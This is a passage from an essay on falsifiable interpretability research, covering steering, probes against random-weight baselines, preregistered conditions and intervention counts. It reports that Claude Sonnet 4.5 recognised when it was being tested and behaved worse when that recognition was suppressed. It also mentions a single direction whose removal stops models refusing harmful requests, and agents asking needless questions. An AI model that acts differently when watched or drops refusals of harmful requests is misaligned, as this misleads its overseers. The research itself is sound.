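Its main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also got better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They made the vector from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better.

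The result was useful even though nobody fully understood the mechanism. Like other steering successes, though, it is limited evidence about the mechanism, because the vector might have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

Under pragmatism, the team mostly stops testing the hard core. When a method fails on a task, the team can switch to another without deciding whether features are the fundamental units of networks. This doesn't refute the hard core, and the team says it can't rule out success for more ambitious work. Some tasks still test specific claims. For example, if one direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests.

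The approach also makes it harder to say that a method just needs more time. The DeepMind team gives exploratory work a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then looks for a task that could confirm its findings. This partly addresses Feyerabend's complaint that Lakatos set no time limit, although the team's limit applies to single projects and not to the whole programme.

### Naming the rival before the test

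Other researchers have kept testing claims about mechanisms but tried to make failed tests count more heavily against those claims. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition. One of their examples was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues had replaced a network's weights with random numbers and found that many methods still produced nearly the same map. An edge detector, which involves no trained network, often produced a similar map.

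Another example was the habit of explaining networks by single neurons. Radford and colleagues found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed it, the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed.

A defender could reply that the network also stores sentiment across many other neurons. Leavitt and Morcos recommend stating such an alternative, and what it predicts, before the test. They start with the claim that selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function, which is too vague for a test to refute, and revise it in steps. In the final version, if single neurons matter, removing neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. If the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons, removing such a direction should lower accuracy more than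 removing single neurons does.

Researchers who do this can't later use distributed encoding as an excuse, because they have already made it a hypothesis that can fail. They could still blame compensation if neither removal had any effect. Leavitt and Morcos also say that the two experiments separate what is necessary from what is sufficient, but both remove activity, so they test only what is necessary.

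### Random networks and redundant units

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions they tested.

Méloux and colleagues recommend a similar check for interpretability. Researchers run their analysis on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, and count the copies, k, that score at least as well. The p-value is then

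p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

They applied this check to probes, using 100 random copies each time. Probes for sentiment in film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at BERT's middle layers. A third test measured how well probes could read the locations of places from Pythia-160M, and the final layers clearly beat layers with random weights.

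After a failed steering test, researchers can retreat to the claim that a probe still finds urgency in the model. Checking whether a probe also finds urgency in random networks limits this retreat. If it does so equally well, its success shows nothing about what the model learned in training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* slightly overstates its case in saying that comparison with fully random networks eliminates all false discoveries of this kind. With a threshold of 0.05, the test still allows a false positive up to 5% of the time.

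Random networks are also a weak baseline, and several explanations may fit the same trained network. In one example, units A and B both copy the input, and either is enough to produce the output. The claim that the network uses only A therefore passes a removal test, and so does the claim that it uses only B. Switching on each unit while the other is inactive refutes both claims, and Mueller recommended this kind of test. Critics can also ask researchers who blame redundancy for a null result to run it.

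### Claims that still cannot fail

In May 2026, six years after Leavitt and Morcos's paper, Lee, Liu and colleagues wrote in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that many causal claims still had no clear way to fail. They describe three problems: changing a feature often affects several behaviours, the same change may work on one input but not on a similar one, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour.

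These problems alone do not make a claim unfalsifiable. It becomes unfalsifiable when researchers never say which inputs it covers, or respond to each failure by saying that the feature works in other contexts. Lee and colleagues want claims to specify a stable unit, the predicted effects of intervening on it, and what counts as success or failure. Researchers who specify a claim this way can't dismiss a failed test by appealing to other contexts.

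They also imagine a translation model whose training text contains only male doctors and no other men. One of its neurons makes it choose masculine words in Spanish. The neuron might respond to doctors or to men. Sentences like those in the training text can't show which, but sentences about female doctors and male teachers could. If researchers predict the neuron's response to these sentences in advance, they can't switch to the other interpretation when the first one fails.

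### Fixing the conditions in advance

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, October 2026) shows what following this advice requires. The paper studied AI agents that asked unnecessary questions. If a user asked the agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and there was only one, the agent might still ask which draft the user meant.

The researchers trained probes to predict whether an agent was about to ask a question, and then changed its activation along the probe's direction. In five models, this turned 72% to 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions. They chose the layer and one of two fixed strengths using only training episodes, so they could not pick whichever layer worked best on the test. But they adopted this procedure after an audit, when they had already compared layers on the test episodes.

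The comparison with random directions is also limited, because the researchers tried them only at the milder strength. Random directions almost never changed a decision there, but the real direction changed just 12% to 20% of decisions in four of the five models. General disruption is still unlikely to explain the larger effect, because the steered replies were nearly always well formed, and in Qwen 95% of them also acted on the right item.

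The most useful result was a failed prediction. Zavattari and colleagues wanted to know when fine-tuning only the layers around the one where steering worked is better than fine-tuning every layer. The narrow method met all their criteria in Qwen but failed in Gemma. The cosine between the direction for asking and a direction for the style of the reply also differed, at 0.12 in Qwen and 0.52 in Gemma. The researchers therefore wrote down a rule that the narrow method works when this cosine is low.

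The next model, OLMo-3, had a cosine of 0.07, and the narrow method failed. The researchers then wrote down a second rule, based on how deep in the network steering worked best. If the two rules disagreed about a new model, the result would decide between them. They also wrote that they would stop searching if both rules made the same wrong prediction. Mistral-Nemo fitted both rules. The rules disagreed about Phi-4, and neither predicted the result correctly. The stopping condition did not cover that case, but the researchers stopped anyway.

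With so few models and so many things to measure, the researchers could easily have found a third rule that fitted every result, but the stopping condition prevented this.

They also amended one condition and said so. Before using an SAE on Gemma, they required it to reconstruct the model's activations well, by a measure that compares the error with the variation between episodes. Their episodes came in nearly identical pairs, so there was little variation and the measure exaggerated the error. They switched to another measure before looking at the results that depended on it. (They also replaced a type of confidence interval that turned out not to apply.)

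The amendment was a good rescue, because anyone can confirm the fault from the design of the episodes. But we have only the researchers' word that the amendment came before the later results. They acknowledge that the same is true of all their advance commitments and decline to call them preregistration.

### What a finite number of experiments can establish

Researchers can also excuse a null result by saying that they tested too few prompts or too few parts of the network. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how many interventions a claim requires. Their lower limit on the average number is

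log(1/α) / D\*,

where α is the acceptable chance of asserting a false claim. D\* measures how much information each intervention gives for telling the actual network apart from the most similar network in which the claim is false. If D\* is zero, no number of interventions of that kind can establish the claim.

Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of attention heads changes the model's answer as predicted on more than 90% of prompts. If the true rate is 92%, D\* is about 0.0024, and with α = 0.05 researchers need at least 1,260 interventions on average. If the true rate is 91%, half as far from the threshold, they need at least 5,230, about four times as many.

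He and colleagues audited 223 claims of the form "at most k heads are enough" in seven language models, registering each claim and its predicted cost before testing it. They certified 220 claims, and the cost was within the predicted range for 89% of these. The usual practice of scoring a batch of prompts was much less reliable. A claim that was false by half a percentage point passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

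Some results count against a strict version of Olah's third claim, that similar circuits form in different networks. Three models from one family all named the capitals of countries almost perfectly. The one with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads to carry the answer, while the smaller and larger ones each needed three.

Showing that nothing works takes far more effort than showing that something does. Researchers need to find only one pair of heads that is enough to prove such a pair exists, but they must rule out every pair to prove that none does. Ruling them all out took He and colleagues between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model.

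Their method could also end the search through the 1,800 steering settings described earlier. Suppose the true rate of emergency recommendations is 10% at every setting, and researchers want to show that no setting raises it to 30%. They would need at least 26 runs to rule out each setting, or about 46,000 in total, which is feasible for a small model. A defender could then no longer argue that another setting would have worked or that the sample was too small.

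This works only for a list that someone has written down. He and colleagues needed at most 200 interventions per model to certify that removing one direction nearly stops five models from refusing harmful requests. But researchers can't show that no direction controls a behaviour by testing directions one by one, because there are infinitely many.
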